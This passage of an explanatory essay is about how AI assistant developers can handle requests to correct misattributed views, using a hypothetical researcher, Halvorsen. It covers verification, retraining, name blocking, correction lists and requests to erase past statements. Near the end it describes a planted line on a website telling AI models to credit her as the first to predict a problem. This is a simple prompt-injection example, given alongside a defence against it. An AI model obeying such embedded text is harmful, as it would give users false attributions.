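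A developer also has to check that a request comes from the right person, because a rival could send a false correction. The easiest solution is for Halvorsen to post the correction on a page or account already known to be hers. Every developer's assistant can then find it, and she doesn't have to write to each company.

### How a correction reaches a trained model

Correcting the original page is useful but slow. After the complaint about its panel, CaML agreed to clarify the panel's focus, and the EA Forum version of its report describes most of the panelists as focused on s-risks. An earlier saved copy of the LessWrong version lacks those words, so an assistant that found that copy would still repeat the uncorrected description.

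A correction may enter the next model's training data, but only alongside every page that repeats the mistake. Researchers have developed ways to edit a single fact in a model's weights, but in tests such edits often fail to carry over to related questions. A model might give Halvorsen's correct view when asked directly and still list her among those who hold the old one.

Blocking a name is quick but crude. In late 2024, ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer because, according to OpenAI, one of its tools had flagged it by mistake. A block also affects everyone with the same name and removes correct attributions along with wrong ones.

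A better approach for current models is a list of confirmed corrections that the assistant consults before attributing a view to someone. The developer can update it the same day, without retraining the model. The list should record what was wrong and link to the evidence, so that the assistant can still discuss Halvorsen's other views. It won't help with models that people run on their own computers, unless those people download it.

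### Keeping people from rewriting their record

An assistant's response should depend on what the person is asking for. If assistants accepted every request, a forecaster could erase a failed prediction and a company could withdraw an inconvenient promise.

| Halvorsen's request | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| "I never said that" | Check the source, and drop the attribution if nothing supports it |
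| "I said it, but I meant something else" | Keep her words and add her explanation |
| "I no longer think so" | Give her new view, and put the old one in the past tense if it is still relevant |
| "I said it, but I want it removed" | Keep it only if it matters to the question |

When MacAskill disputed Bensinger's account of MacAskill's earlier outlook, he pointed to his own 2015 book, which is stronger evidence than memory alone because anyone can read it. If Halvorsen says in 2026 that she always doubted a method, but her 2023 post praises it, an assistant can report both statements with their dates and let readers judge.

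The last request in the table is the hardest. A chief executive's promise about safety should stay on record, because people relied on it. A student's offhand forecast from years ago usually has no value to readers, so the assistant can leave it out even if the student never asks. Similarly, Wikipedia editors who can't agree on whether to delete an article about a little-known person may delete it if that person asks, but this rule doesn't cover prominent politicians. European data protection law gives people a right to have some data erased, with exceptions that include freedom of expression.

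Some people may try to influence assistants directly. For example, Halvorsen could add a line to her website telling AI models to describe her as the first person to predict a problem. OpenAI instructs its models to treat commands in web pages as information that has no authority by default. Her site is good evidence of what she thinks now, but whether she made the prediction first depends on what she and others wrote at the time.

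Developers can guard against less noticeable changes by keeping a dated history of each correction, including who requested it and what the earlier entry said. The history should be public when the correction concerns a company or a public figure. For a private person, it may be better to show it only to an independent reviewer, since a public log would keep spreading the false claims about them.
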